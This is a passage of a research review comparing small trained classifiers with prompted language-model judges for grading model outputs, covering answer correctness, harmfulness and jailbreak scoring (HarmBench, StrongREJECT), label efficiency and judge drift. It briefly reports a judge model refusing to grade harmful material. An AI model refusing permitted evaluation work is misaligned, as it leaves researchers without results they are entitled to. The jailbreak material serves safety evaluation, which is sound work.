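The biggest comparison, *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026), uses questions with known answers. 36 open-weight models answered questions from 15 standard tests. Six are multiple-choice, four ask for an answer from a passage, and five are maths. The judge gets the question, the model's answer and the correct answer, and decides whether the model was right.

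Evaluators often use a simple program for this job. It looks for the words "Final answer" and compares what follows with the correct answer. The program agreed with the study's labels on only 73.0% of the passage questions, and many of the disagreements occurred because a model had put the right words inside a longer sentence. On multiple-choice questions it agreed 88.8% of the time, but its mistakes were spread so unevenly across models that Qwen-3 32B fell about 18 places in the ranking of the 36 models.

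The trained judge is an encoder with 210 million weights. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained it on about one million triplets of question, answer and reference, from seven of the 15 tests. The language model Nemotron-Super-v1.5 produced all the labels for both training and testing. The two prompted judges in the table, from Alibaba and Google, are roughly 60 times as large. They answered "true" or "false" without reasoning first, because reasoning didn't make them more accurate.

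| Agreement with Nemotron's labels (%) | In the training data? | Encoder | Qwen-3 14B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | Yes | 99.7 | 98.9 | 99.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Yes | 98.5 | 98.6 | 98.3 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | Yes | 98.8 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| SQuAD-v2 (passages) | Yes | 89.3 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | No | 93.5 | 95.3 | 92.5 |
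| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | No | 98.6 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| ASDiv (maths word problems) | No | 95.1 | 97.8 | 96.3 |
| CoQA (passages) | No | 88.2 | 80.9 | 90.0 |
| DROP (passages) | No | 88.2 | 89.5 | 92.5 |
| Average of all 7 training tests | Yes | 95.7 | 93.8 | 94.4 |
| Average of all 8 held-out tests | No | 92.8 | 92.9 | 93.7 |

The encoder leads by one or two points on the tests it trained on, and nearly all of its lead over Gemma comes from SQuAD-v2. Qwen-3 0.6B, a tiny generative model fine-tuned on the encoder's data, also beat both large judges on SQuAD-v2, scoring 84.9%. Both small models probably learned some pattern in Nemotron's labels during training that a prompted judge has no access to.

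The encoder loses its lead on the held-out tests. Qwen beats it on seven of the eight, mostly by less than two points, and Gemma beats it on five. The encoder's worst loss is to Gemma on DROP, where answers often require counting or arithmetic with facts from the passage. On CoQA, which has conversational questions about a passage, the encoder loses to Gemma but is well ahead of Qwen. This is still a fairly easy test of how the encoder handles new tasks, because every held-out test is of a type it saw in training.

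Some of the accuracies are also less impressive than they look. The generators solved only about 20% of AIME24, a set of maths competition problems, so a judge that rejected every answer would score about 80%. The encoder scored 89.8% on this set, and both prompted judges scored 90.5%.

Eleven people checked a random sample of the outputs, 3,212 labels in all, and agreed with Nemotron's labels on 97.5%. The 2.5% disagreement is larger than most of the gaps in the table. On ARC-Easy, for instance, people agreed with Nemotron on 96.9% of answers. If the encoder agrees with Nemotron on 99.7%, it must agree with people on about 97%.

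Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues offer a formula for estimating a judge's agreement with people, $A_H$, from its agreement with Nemotron, $A_S$, and Nemotron's own agreement with people, $\rho$:

$$A_H = (2\rho - 1)\,A_S + 1 - \rho$$

On DROP, where $\rho$ is 0.967, the formula lowers the encoder from 88.2% to 85.7% and Gemma from 92.5% to 89.7%. It can't change which judge ranks first on a test, because it shrinks every gap by the same proportion. It also assumes that a judge is as likely to agree with Nemotron on the disputed answers as on the rest. That is doubtful, because a third of the disputed answers were ambiguous and judges are likely to differ on those too.

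Without that assumption, one judge might agree with people on every disputed answer while another agreed with Nemotron. Their gap could then shift by twice the share of disputed answers, or about 5 points overall. Only the encoder's leads over both prompted judges on SQuAD-v2 and over Qwen on CoQA are large enough that they would remain in this worst case. The safest conclusion is that the encoder and the two prompted judges are about equally good on most of these tests.

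The results are more encouraging for new generators. The researchers retrained the encoder without the outputs of certain model families, including Ministral-3, LFM-2, EuroLLM and Apertus, and tested it on those outputs. Accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point. One of the larger drops was from 87.4% to 84.4%, for LFM-2 0.7B on passage questions.

The encoder's accuracy varied much more than that between generators, even though the training data included outputs from all of them. On maths, it correctly judged 98.5% of EuroLLM 1.7B's answers but only 81.4% of Ministral-3 3B's, a gap large enough to distort a ranking.

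A change in answer format also lowered scores more than a new generator did. An encoder trained on answers that ended with "Final answer" scored 84.3% on free-form passage answers, compared with 91.6% for one trained on free-form answers.

A prompted judge has to be fairly large to be competitive in these comparisons. Without fine-tuning, Qwen-3 0.6B scored 50.2% on MMLU, and accuracy levelled off only at around 10 billion weights. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues tested 13 judge models on answers from nine other models. Only the best and largest judges agreed reasonably well with people, and even their scores differed from human scores by up to 5 points.

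### Recognising harmful responses

A judge of harmfulness has no correct answer to compare a response with, so it must apply a definition. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on language models, counts an attack as successful if the response is a clear attempt at the harmful task, even if the attempt fails. Its judge is a generative model fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B.

The builders first had people label about 600 responses, then tuned a GPT-4 prompt until GPT-4's labels agreed well with the human labels. GPT-4 then labelled new batches of 10,000 to 15,000 responses. The builders collected the cases where Llama disagreed with GPT-4, retrained Llama on them, and repeated this 15 times.

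The finished judge agreed with people on 93.2% of the 600 responses. GPT-4 agreed on 88.4%, a RoBERTa encoder from an earlier project on 75.4%, and Llama Guard, Meta's safety filter, on 66.9%. The two older trained judges, RoBERTa and Llama Guard, did about as well as a search for refusal phrases, which agreed on 69.9%.

The 88.4% is for GPT-4 with a prompt from an earlier paper, not the tuned prompt that produced the training labels, so it doesn't show that the student outperformed its teacher. According to *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), the earlier prompt is for judging how far a response violates ethical, legal or safety guidelines, which is a different question from the tuned prompt's.

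The fine-tuned judge also did better in a second *HarmBench* test. On harmful text that answered a different request, which the benchmark doesn't count as a success, it was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 78.7% for GPT-4 with the older prompt. The gap was smaller on responses that opened with a refusal and then complied, at 95.7% against 89.0%.

The 93.2% is probably somewhat high as well. The builders tuned the GPT-4 prompt on those same 600 responses and tracked Llama's accuracy on them through all 15 rounds, so the responses were a development set, not an independent test. The description of the validation set also omits how often the annotators agreed with each other.

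Souly and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they built two judges for the same definition and checked both against people. Their subject was jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They argued that a jailbreak hasn't really worked if the response is useless to the attacker, and wrote a rubric to reflect this. GPT-4o-mini decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is, and a program combines the three, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

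$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

The second judge is Gemma 2B, fine-tuned on about 15,000 responses that the rubric judge had scored. Five people rated each of 1,361 responses to 60 requests, and the researchers used the median as the human score. None of these benchmark responses were in Gemma's training data. The errors below are average distances from the human score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

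| | Rubric judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Small judge (Gemma 2B) | *HarmBench* judge (Llama 2 13B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on all responses | 0.077 | 0.084 | 0.090 |
| Error on responses people scored above 0 | 0.196 | 0.244 | 0.239 |
| Rank correlation across jailbreaks | 0.846 | 0.900 | 0.819 |

The three judges are practically tied over all responses. But the published averages imply that people gave about three quarters of the responses a score of 0, and both of Souly and colleagues' judges are very good at recognising those. On the responses with at least some harmful content, the small judge's error is a quarter larger than the rubric judge's. Although the small judge can give intermediate scores, it does no better on these responses than the *HarmBench* judge, which can only answer yes or no.

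Some older prompted judges also did better than the small judge on these responses. GPT-4 Judge, for example, had an error of 0.212 on them, but it overrated harmless responses so much that its overall error was 0.262. A single average can therefore favour a judge that does well on the easy responses that make up most of the set.

The rank correlation measures how closely each judge's ordering of the jailbreaks used against GPT-3.5 Turbo matches the human ordering, where 1 is a perfect match. The small judge scored highest, but the human check covered only 17 jailbreaks, so a difference between 0.900 and 0.846 could easily be chance. All three judges can still tell strong jailbreaks from weak ones in this set, unlike a search for refusal phrases, which had a correlation of −0.394. Other researchers have since audited both benchmarks' judges on newer outputs, which is a harder test.

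### Specialised judges and unfamiliar criteria

Developers often want to use a downloaded fine-tuned judge for a slightly different question from the one it learned. Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested such use on eight judging tasks in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*. Six tasks concern unwanted outputs, such as illegal advice, personal information or text that could hurt a brand's reputation. The other two concern similarity of meaning and truthfulness. One person labelled all 534 items.

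The study tested 37 general-purpose models with five kinds of prompt, then narrowed these down to 12 models and three prompts. The best of the 36 remaining combinations, GPT-4o with instructions to reason step by step, reached an F1 of 0.96. Its score on new items would probably be a bit lower, because it was picked as the best of 36 and the earlier rounds had used parts of the same data.

They also compared five models fine-tuned for judging or filtering with Qwen2.5 7B, a general-purpose model about the same size as most of them, which was given a basic prompt. On average, Qwen2.5 beat all five. The two versions of Google's filter ShieldGemma did about as well as random guessing. Prometheus 2, which was built to follow custom criteria, beat Qwen2.5 only on personal information. Its lack of training on yes-or-no verdicts may have hurt its results.

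Granite 3 Guardian, IBM's safety filter, was the exception. It beat Qwen2.5 on four of the six tasks within its intended use. This is weak evidence that a trained judge does well on the label it learned, because each task has only 34 to 113 items and a few different verdicts could change how many tasks it won.

These results are a reason not to use a specialised judge off the shelf for a new definition. Nobody in this study trained a judge for the new definition, so the results aren't evidence against doing that. JudgeLM had similar trouble in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' tests, where even the version with 33 billion weights reached only 66.6% on MMLU. JudgeLM normally grades answers from 1 to 10, so the researchers had to convert its grades into right and wrong.

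The F1 scores only partly reflect how often the prompted judges failed to give a usable verdict. Biskupski and Kleber weighted each task by its number of usable verdicts, so an unreadable verdict reduced the task's weight instead of counting as an error. On the jailbreak items, open models with up to 32 billion parameters commonly gave a readable verdict only 74% to 85% of the time when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused to judge harmful material. Content filters also blocked so many inputs to OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini that the researchers had to drop those models.

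### Cost and speed

In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) timed two encoders and Llama Guard 4, a fine-tuned generative judge with 12 billion weights, on the same machine. The smaller encoder, with 150 million weights, scored up to 245 responses per second, compared with 1.3 for Llama Guard. The typical wait for a verdict was 3.6 milliseconds for the encoder and 718 milliseconds for Llama Guard. At the machine's rental price of $22.03 an hour, scoring a million responses costs about $25 with the encoder and $4,700 with Llama Guard.

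The machine used V100 chips, which date from 2017, so the ratio is probably much smaller in a well-chosen setup. Souly and colleagues could run a dozen jailbreaks on their 313 requests and have GPT-4o-mini score the results for less than $1, which is under $270 per million responses. Their own small judge, running on a single graphics card, was about as fast as GPT-4o-mini. They spent $2,500 on human ratings, or about $1.84 per response.

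For a benchmark with a few thousand responses, using an encoder instead of a cheap prompted model saves about a dollar, and someone has to build the encoder first. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained theirs in about 20 hours on graphics processors, though two hours and 100,000 triplets were enough for multiple-choice and maths questions. Their encoder takes about a fifth of a second per answer on an ordinary laptop processor. But both the price per response and the delay matter for a filter that has to check every message on a busy service before the user sees it.

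Jeon and colleagues compared accuracy too, but their test labels describe whether the request was harmful. A model can refuse a harmful request, so those scores don't measure how well a judge recognises harmful responses.

### What the small classifiers' best tasks have in common

Small classifiers match large judges when the text they receive contains most of what decides the label, and when the label always means the same thing. A reference answer helps a great deal with both. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained an encoder without showing it the questions, its accuracy stayed at 93.9% on maths and fell only from 97.7% to 97.3% on multiple choice. Judging those tests mostly means checking whether two answers match, which requires no knowledge of physics or algebra. On passage questions, where the judge has to understand what was asked, accuracy fell from 89.2% to 84.2%. The encoder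 lost to Gemma on DROP and CoQA, which are both passage tests.

When the label is narrow, a trained classifier can match a prompted model even without a reference answer. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026), BERT and two related encoders matched or beat prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard datasets, including film reviews sorted by sentiment and news stories sorted by topic. These labels are simple and settled, but people wrote the texts, so the results are only indirect evidence about judging model outputs.

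"Harmful" is a much less settled label. Jeon and colleagues ran seven judges on 563,000 responses to create training labels, and the judges agreed poorly, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.23. Two of the seven used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with different instructions, and the kappa between them was 0.03. Most of the disagreement between those two must come from what the instructions count as harmful.

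Overall accuracy also depends on the share of hard cases. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested newer prompted judges on an accuracy-classification task. GLM-5.3 was right 96.7% of the time at its default setting. However, the published error rates imply that only about 140 of the roughly 1,800 items were ambiguous, and that those items accounted for 56 of the model's 59 errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a similar overall score but got 70% of the ambiguous items right, compared with 60% for GLM-5.3.

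That study included no trained judge, but it helps explain how judges of very different sizes can all score around 97%. Most items are easy, so the ones on which the judges differ barely affect overall accuracy. Anyone who wants to replace a large judge with a small classifier should therefore compare the two separately on the hard cases, as Souly and colleagues did with the responses that people scored above zero.

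## Experiments that vary the number of labelled examples

The trained judges in those comparisons learned from thousands of labels, and in one case from about a million. Someone who has just written a new definition of refusal may have fifty. They can put those labels in a prompt as examples or use them to train a small classifier, and several groups have measured how many labels it takes before training works better.

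### The break-even point

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, looked for the break-even point on eight tasks. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar encoder, on training sets ranging from 10 labelled examples to the full dataset. They also prompted six general models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B, with or without examples.

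Each run draws different examples at random, so the results vary. Pecher and colleagues repeated the encoder training 100 times for each number of labels and reported two figures. The first is the number of labels at which the average encoder beats the average prompt. The second is the number at which an encoder one standard deviation below its average beats a prompt one standard deviation above its average. The table gives both figures for the best model of each kind.

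| Task | Classes | Labels to beat a zero-shot prompt | Labels to beat a prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment) | 2 | 350 / 900 | 9,000 / 20,000 |
| MRPC (same meaning or not) | 2 | 350 / 500 | 375 / 700 |
| CoLA (grammatical or not) | 2 | 350 / 700 | 500 / never |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 2 | 4,250 / 6,000 | 5,000 / never |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 40 / 60 | 300 / 800 |
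| TREC (types of question) | 6 | 30 / 50 | 250 / 600 |
| SNIPS (intent of a request) | 7 | 30 / 40 | 50 / never |
| DBpedia (topics) | 14 | 40 / 40 | 50 / 100 |

The study is best known for finding that fine-tuned models need an average of about 100 labels to match prompted ones. That average combines results for strong and weak models, and the fine-tuned models include generative models as well as encoders. The generative models came close to their full accuracy with only 10 labels. In the study's table, the median number of labels an encoder needs to match the best prompted model is about 200 when the prompt contains no examples and 340 when it does.

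Allowing for variance doubles or triples the number of labels a trained classifier typically needs to beat a prompted model. On SNIPS, 50 labels are enough on average, but even the full 15,000 don't guarantee that the classifier will beat a model with a lucky prompt. Most of the variance came from the random choice of examples.

The encoders needed far fewer labels on the tasks with many classes. Those tasks are also mostly about topics, which can be recognized from a few telltale words, so the number of classes may not be the cause. Judges of refusal or harm usually answer a yes-or-no question, so the top four rows are the better guide. They suggest that an encoder needs several hundred to several thousand labels to break even with a prompted model, not counting the labels that either kind of judge needs for validation. This is a rough estimate, because people wrote most of these texts and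 the prompted models are now old. A stronger prompted model would raise the break-even point.

### What a few examples add to a prompt

Examples in a prompt don't always help. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five models sort 200 AG News articles into four topics, with zero to eight examples in the prompt. They measured performance by F1, averaged over the topics.

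| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Gemini and GPT-4o-mini gained at most 4 and 5 points respectively. These gains could be due to chance, since the test used 200 articles and Dwivedi and Soni estimate that detecting gains of this size would take at least 700. The gains are similar to the small rise that *SORRY-Bench* found when GPT-4o judged refusals. Llama 3.1 8B improved greatly with a single example, probably because the example showed it the answer format. The two larger Llama models did best with no examples, so a model's size doesn't predict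 whether examples will help.

The exact shape of these curves is less reliable. Dwivedi and Soni used one fixed set of examples at each count, so the effect of the number can't be separated from the effect of the particular examples. Also, with fewer than four examples, at least one of the four topics has no example.

Their first results for Llama 3.3 70B were much worse than those in the table, because the program that extracted verdicts from the replies often failed to find one. It failed on 19.5% of replies to the zero-shot prompt and on 76% with five examples, where the measured F1 was 0.26. A new program cut the failures to 2%, and F1 rose to 0.79. The extraction errors had therefore lowered F1 more than the examples had. They also became more common with more examples, so checking only the zero-shot prompt would have missed most of them.

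The cause is less clear. Dwivedi and Soni blame wordy replies that put the label inside a sentence, but the first program, as printed, searches the whole reply for a label and should have found it. They also capped replies at 20 tokens (word pieces), which would have cut off their own sample reply before it reached the label.

### Partly correct answers

*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) compared trained classifiers with prompted models at marking high-school students' biology answers. Because the answers come from students, the results bear on model outputs only by analogy, but judges of model outputs also often mark free text against a list of criteria.

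The training data were answers from 669 students at 25 schools to two questions, one on how carbon monoxide from smoking makes exercise harder and one on how anaemia does. A biology-education expert marked whether each answer contained each of ten elements of a full explanation. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues used these marks and a Hebrew encoder, as the answers were in Hebrew, to train 20 classifiers, one for each element of each question's answer. The test set was 304 answers from 152 other students, collected two years later and marked by the same expert.

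GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 marked the test answers one element at a time. Each prompt contained scoring instructions and ten marked answers, five with the element and five without. Each model gave three verdicts on every element, and the majority verdict counted. A second human expert also marked the answers.

The table shows how many of the ten elements each marker scored differently from the first expert. Guessing would give about 5 disagreements. The rows labelled 4–7 are averages over four score levels.

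| Elements present, according to the expert | Second human | Trained classifiers | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, only 2 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking: 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Smoking: 4–7 | 0.28 | 1.19 | 1.37 | 2.59 | 2.33 | 3.07 |
| Smoking: 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Anaemia: 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 5.57 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
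| Anaemia: 4–7 | 0.27 | 1.26 | 3.95 | 2.51 | 2.54 | 3.12 |
| Anaemia: 10 | 0.09 | 1.18 | 2.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On partly correct answers, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o disagreed with the expert on about 2.5 elements, twice as many as the classifiers and nine times as many as the second human. On fully correct answers, the GPT models were almost perfect and beat the classifiers on both questions. They also did fairly well on answers with nothing right, so they weren't simply ticking every element, which would have given zero disagreements on the fully correct answers.

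Claude was the best of the prompted models on the smoking question and by far the worst on the anaemia question, where it credited answers that contained none of the ten elements with more than five of them. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues don't explain this, though they note that the prompts were originally written for GPT-4o. The two questions share a rubric and expect the same line of argument, yet validating Claude on the smoking question alone would not have revealed how badly it graded the anaemia answers.

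GPT-4o's average disagreement fell from 1.89 to 1.40 elements on smoking and from 2.01 to 1.38 on anaemia when the number of labelled examples rose from two to ten. Most of the drop had come by the sixth example. The classifiers' average disagreement was lower, at 0.79 elements on smoking and 0.88 on anaemia.

The classifiers' lead may not be due only to the number of labels, because they also learned from the same expert whose marks were used to score the test. That expert's rules can't be very personal, since the second expert agreed so closely. But the two had marked some of the training answers together, and they may have settled points that the prompts never mention. The study has no classifiers trained on fewer answers, so it doesn't show how many labels a classifier needs to match a prompted model.

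Souly and colleagues found the reverse for harmful responses, where the small trained judge was worse than the prompted one on the partial cases. This may be because their judge learned from a prompted model's scores, while these classifiers learned from a human expert.

Prompting GPT-5.2 and Claude cost about $1,000 in total, or roughly $1.64 per answer for each model, because this design needed 30 verdicts per answer. That is close to what Souly and colleagues paid for human ratings.

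### A classifier for a single topic

In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) trained a separate classifier for each topic in a test of search engines. In such tests, a human assessor usually judges which documents are relevant to a topic, but later search engines find documents that nobody has judged. Each classifier is trained on 64 to 256 judgements by one assessor and predicts the rest. It adds a small set of weights to monoT5, an existing model for ranking search results.

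Gienapp and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. The classifiers reached 0.81 to 0.88, and 64 or 128 judgements were enough to reach 0.81. Five prompted models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, reached only 0.32 to 0.58 and called many more documents relevant than the assessors did.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Gienapp and colleagues calculated alpha over all the labels, which seems to include those for documents the classifiers were trained on. On documents held out of training, the classifiers still did very well on two collections and improved little beyond 128 judgements. On a third collection, which was less like the data monoT5 was originally trained on, their average precision was only 0.70 to 0.75.

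The 128 labels also cover only one topic. Labelling that many documents for each of the 54 topics in the main test takes about 6,900 judgements. Gienapp and colleagues rule out using a classifier on any topic other than the one it was trained on. The nearest equivalent for model outputs would be a benchmark with a few fixed questions that new models keep answering, where training one classifier per question might be worth the labelling effort.

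### How examples tie a prompted judge to their source

Gienapp and colleagues also gave the prompted models eight judged documents from the same topic. This lowered the alpha of Ministral-3, a model with 14 billion weights, from 0.49 to 0.32 with one prompt and raised it from 0.33 to 0.47 with another. The other models' alphas changed less.

An example in a prompt shows the judge the form of the verdict, where the line between the labels falls, and what a typical output looks like. Examples can mislead the judge about what is typical. If every refusal among them opens with an apology, the judge may rely on the apology to identify refusals and miss those that change the subject. A trained classifier has the same problem with its training data, but examples in a prompt are much quicker to replace.

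Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared scores from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B with human scores. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. For student essays, they added three labelled examples to the prompt, all responses to the same writing task as the essay being scored. GPT-4o's agreement rose on every criterion, for instance from 0.45 to 0.55 on word choice in one task, though the new prompts also added background information. Llama's results were mixed.

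To test judges on model outputs, Huynh and colleagues used five language models' answers to 50 instructions and took the examples from other instructions. When the judges answered yes-or-no questions about each output, GPT-4o went from 0.46 to 0.47 and Llama from 0.45 to 0.43. When they gave a single overall score, GPT-4o improved from 0.54 to 0.59 and Llama from 0.47 to 0.58, but neither gain was statistically significant. This fits the idea that examples help most on the task they came from, but doesn't prove it, because essays and model outputs also differ in other ways.

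Work on search relevance supports the same conclusion. According to *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), McKechnie and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing examples for one Llama model and recommended using many examples, all from the same query as the document being judged. Every new query then needs its own human labels, which removes the main advantage of a prompted judge.

Otero and Parapar (2026), in *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, show how much such examples can help a small model. On one collection, Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 0.76 with no examples, 0.84 with one random example from the same topic and 0.86 with three. Using three relevant documents as the examples raised F1 to 0.88, so a balanced set isn't always best. On a collection of long documents, one relevant example raised F1 from 0.52 to 0.77, but three raised it only to 0.73.

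Otero and Parapar also had a model read the judged documents and write a description of what counts as relevant. They then put this description in the judge's prompt in place of the documents. This consistently worked better than giving the judge the examples themselves, most clearly on long documents. A person can also read and correct the description.

None of these studies tested the order of the examples separately. Dwivedi and Soni cite earlier work on other classification tasks in which reordering the same examples changed some models' accuracy by up to 30%. A developer who uses a few-shot prompt should therefore validate it with the exact examples and order that the judge will use. Fine-tuned generative judges gain nothing from added examples, so there is little reason to include any in their prompts.

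### Prompts learned from labels

Labelled examples can also be used to train part of a prompt instead of appearing in it. A language model turns each word piece into a list of numbers, called a vector, before processing it. Soft prompt tuning adds a few vectors that don't correspond to any words in front of the text. Training adjusts these vectors, but not the model's weights, to make the human label the most likely output.

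Mozes and colleagues tried this in 2023 with between 10 and 2,000 labels. In one test, on offensive sentences that people had written to fool a classifier, 80 labels were enough for Google's PaLM 62B to beat both the same model with 12 examples in its prompt and a BERT classifier trained on 24,000 labels. The smaller T5 XXL, with 11 billion weights, needed 500. Comparing these results with those for Pecher and colleagues' encoders suggests that a large model needs fewer labels because it has already learned more about the task.

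In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) applied the method to chatbot outputs. They trained on 9,615 replies from shopping conversations and tested on 1,941 others. Three people had rated every reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The judges were four open models, two Qwen and two Llama, with 32 learned vectors for each combination of model and quality.

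The vectors improved agreement in all 12 combinations. With them, Qwen 3.5 9B outperformed two larger commercial judges, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on all three qualities. That comparison somewhat favours Qwen, because Janusko and colleagues trained two versions of the vectors and reported whichever did better on the test set. The GPT judges also had only a short rubric, and the wording of the rubric mattered a lot. With the short version, the untrained Qwen 3.5 9B had an alpha of −0.40 for toxicity, worse than chance, because it rated most replies very toxic. With the full guidelines that the human raters used, its alpha was 0.76 without any training. The learned vectors did better still, but the full guidelines alone achieved most of the improvement.

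The vectors themselves encode much of the definition. Qwen 3.5 9B did slightly better with the vectors alone than with the short rubric added, though the scores were read out differently in the two tests. For Llama 3.1 8B, removing the rubric lowered alpha on toxicity from 0.75 to 0.58.

Janusko and colleagues then tried the toxicity vectors on 940 texts from ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements unrelated to shopping. The vectors still helped all four models, three of which had done worse than chance without them. But the best alpha was 0.62, for Qwen 3.5 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.41.

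## Experiments that change the outputs or the task

When Janusko and colleagues moved their learned vectors from shopping replies to ToxiGen, the topic, generators and human raters all changed at once, so the lower agreement could have several causes. Other researchers have tried to change one thing at a time, such as the generator, the questions, the form of the verdict, the definition or the writing style.

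### Newer generators

Singh and colleagues studied how long a fine-tuned judge stays useful as generators improve. They had nine open models answer competition-style maths problems with known answers, then divided the models into weak and strong generators by how many problems they solved. The four weak generators, such as Gemma 2 9B, solved 17% to 26%. The five strong ones, such as Llama 3.3 70B, solved 42% to 50% and were mostly newer.

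Each test item is a problem with two answers from the same generator, one right and one wrong. The judge has to pick the right one without seeing a reference answer. It gets credit only if it picks correctly both times when shown the answers in each order, so random guessing would score 25%.

Three open models served as judges. GPT-4o wrote several explanations and verdicts for each training pair, and the judges learned from these in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the judge to reproduce the explanations with the right verdict. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, makes those explanations more probable relative to those with the wrong verdict. The third method does both at once and was usually the most accurate, so the table gives its results.

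| Judge | Trained on | Weak answers, new questions (%) | Strong answers, new questions (%) | Strong answers, training questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Nothing | 30.8 | 27.8 | 28.4 |
| | Weak answers | 58.5 | 55.3 | 60.5 |
| | Strong answers | 57.6 | 59.3 | 65.2 |
| Ministral 8B | Nothing | 33.8 | 29.1 | 28.7 |
| | Weak answers | 56.7 | 53.3 | 56.4 |
| | Strong answers | 58.8 | 60.9 | 67.3 |
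| Mistral Small 24B | Nothing | 40.8 | 38.0 | 37.7 |
| | Weak answers | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.9 |
| | Strong answers | 68.5 | 71.1 | 81.3 |

Let $A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})$ be the accuracy on strong answers of a judge trained on weak ones. Singh and colleagues' two main measures are

$$\text{FutureProof} = A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

$$\text{RefreshAdvantage} = A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

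FutureProof was negative for all nine combinations of judge and training method, from −0.9 to −6.2 points. Outdated training can explain only part of this, since the untrained judges also did worse on strong answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. Stronger models perhaps make mistakes that are harder to spot. Mistral Small was the only judge whose loss in the table after training, 6.2 points, was clearly larger than its loss without training.

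RefreshAdvantage is the better measure of outdated training because it compares two judges on the same answers. It was positive in all nine combinations and averaged about 4 points. The largest gain was 7.6 points, for Ministral, which rose from 53.3% to 60.9%. Singh and colleagues tested two of the judges on MMLU-Pro and found gains of 1.3 to 4.4 points, so the benefit of retraining depends on the subject.

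An outdated judge was still far better than an untrained one. Ministral trained on weak answers scored 53.3% on strong answers, compared with 29.1% before training. The experiment didn't compare the outdated fine-tuned judge with a large prompted judge, which is the obvious alternative.

Two more measures cover the reverse case, in which a judge trained on strong answers scores weak ones:

$$\text{BackCompatibility} = A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

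$$\text{CompatibilityShift} = A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}})$$

BackCompatibility ranged from −3.3 to +2.1 points on maths and from −0.2 to +1.4 on MMLU-Pro, so a developer who retrains a judge for new models can usually rescore the old ones with it with little loss in performance. CompatibilityShift was negative in eight of the nine maths combinations, meaning that judges trained on strong answers did better on strong answers than on weak ones. Untrained judges did better on weak answers, so matching the training data to the generators more than made up for strong answers being harder to judge.

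Singh and colleagues also tried an update that takes less compute, giving judges already trained on weak answers some further DPO training on strong ones. Llama's accuracy on strong answers rose from 33.9% to 37.2% and Mistral Small's from 65.4% to 66.1%, while Ministral's stayed at about 54.9%. Judges trained from scratch on strong answers with the same method were still 3.7 to 4.3 points more accurate.

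Further training did little to improve two of the three judges that Singh and colleagues tested. They conclude that it removes most of the advantage of starting again, but the near-zero figures they cite measure the updated judges' improvement over the old ones, so they don't support that conclusion. The extra training was only about a third as long as the original training, and a longer run might work better.

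### New questions

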